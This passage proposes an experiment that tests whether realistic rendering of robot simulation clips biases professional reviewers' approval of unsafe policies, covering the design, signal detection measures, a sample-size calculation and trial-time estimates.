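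An experiment could measure how much polish changes safety decisions, if at all. Researchers would start with 20 robot policies that had proved safe in real trials and 20 that had proved unsafe. Each unsafe policy could be a copy of a safe one with an added fault, such as late braking, much as Liu and Gao compared flawed programs with corrected versions of the same code.

The researchers would run all 40 policies in a conventional simulator that they had checked against the real trials, and save every position and movement. They would then render each run twice, once with flat grey surfaces and once with realistic textures and lighting, keeping the camera angle, speed and length the same. Both versions should include simple shadows, because shadows help people judge distance and having them only in the polished version would give it an advantage. The clips of unsafe policies must show some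 sign of the fault, or nobody could detect it.

A computer would assign each reviewer at random to the plain or the polished version. Reviewers would ideally be people who approve robots for a living. They would see several runs of each policy, learn the consequences of a wrong approval and a wrong rejection, and then approve or reject the policy. The researchers would commit to their analysis in advance and calculate d′ and c for each reviewer.

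If polish makes reviewers lenient, c will be higher in the polished group while d′ stays about the same. If the realistic images contain useful information, d′ will be higher. A lower c would mean that polish makes reviewers stricter, just as elaborate accounts of checking made Chen and colleagues' AI auditors stricter.

The number of reviewers needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is roughly:

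n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose δ is a shift of 0.25 in c, about half the shift in the invented example in the first section. If reviewers' true thresholds have a standard deviation of 0.4, the added uncertainty from judging only 40 policies raises σ to about 0.46. Each group then needs about 53 reviewers. With that many, the experiment would reliably detect changes in d′ only if they were fairly large, about 0.37 or more, so a non-significant result would not prove that polish leaves discrimination unchanged.

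The real trials would be the most time-consuming part. It takes about 60 runs without a failure to put an upper bound of about 5% on a policy's failure rate, so testing 20 safe policies would take 1,200 runs. Testing 20 unsafe policies at 20 runs each would add 400. At six minutes each, the 1,600 runs would take 160 hours, plus the time spent on policies that turned out to be neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe.

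Showing each reviewer only one version would keep them from guessing the experiment's purpose. But it could understate the bias if polish, like ease of reading, influences people more when they can compare versions. A second experiment could therefore show each reviewer some policies in each version, as a company might see when comparing a supplier's polished simulation with its own crude one.
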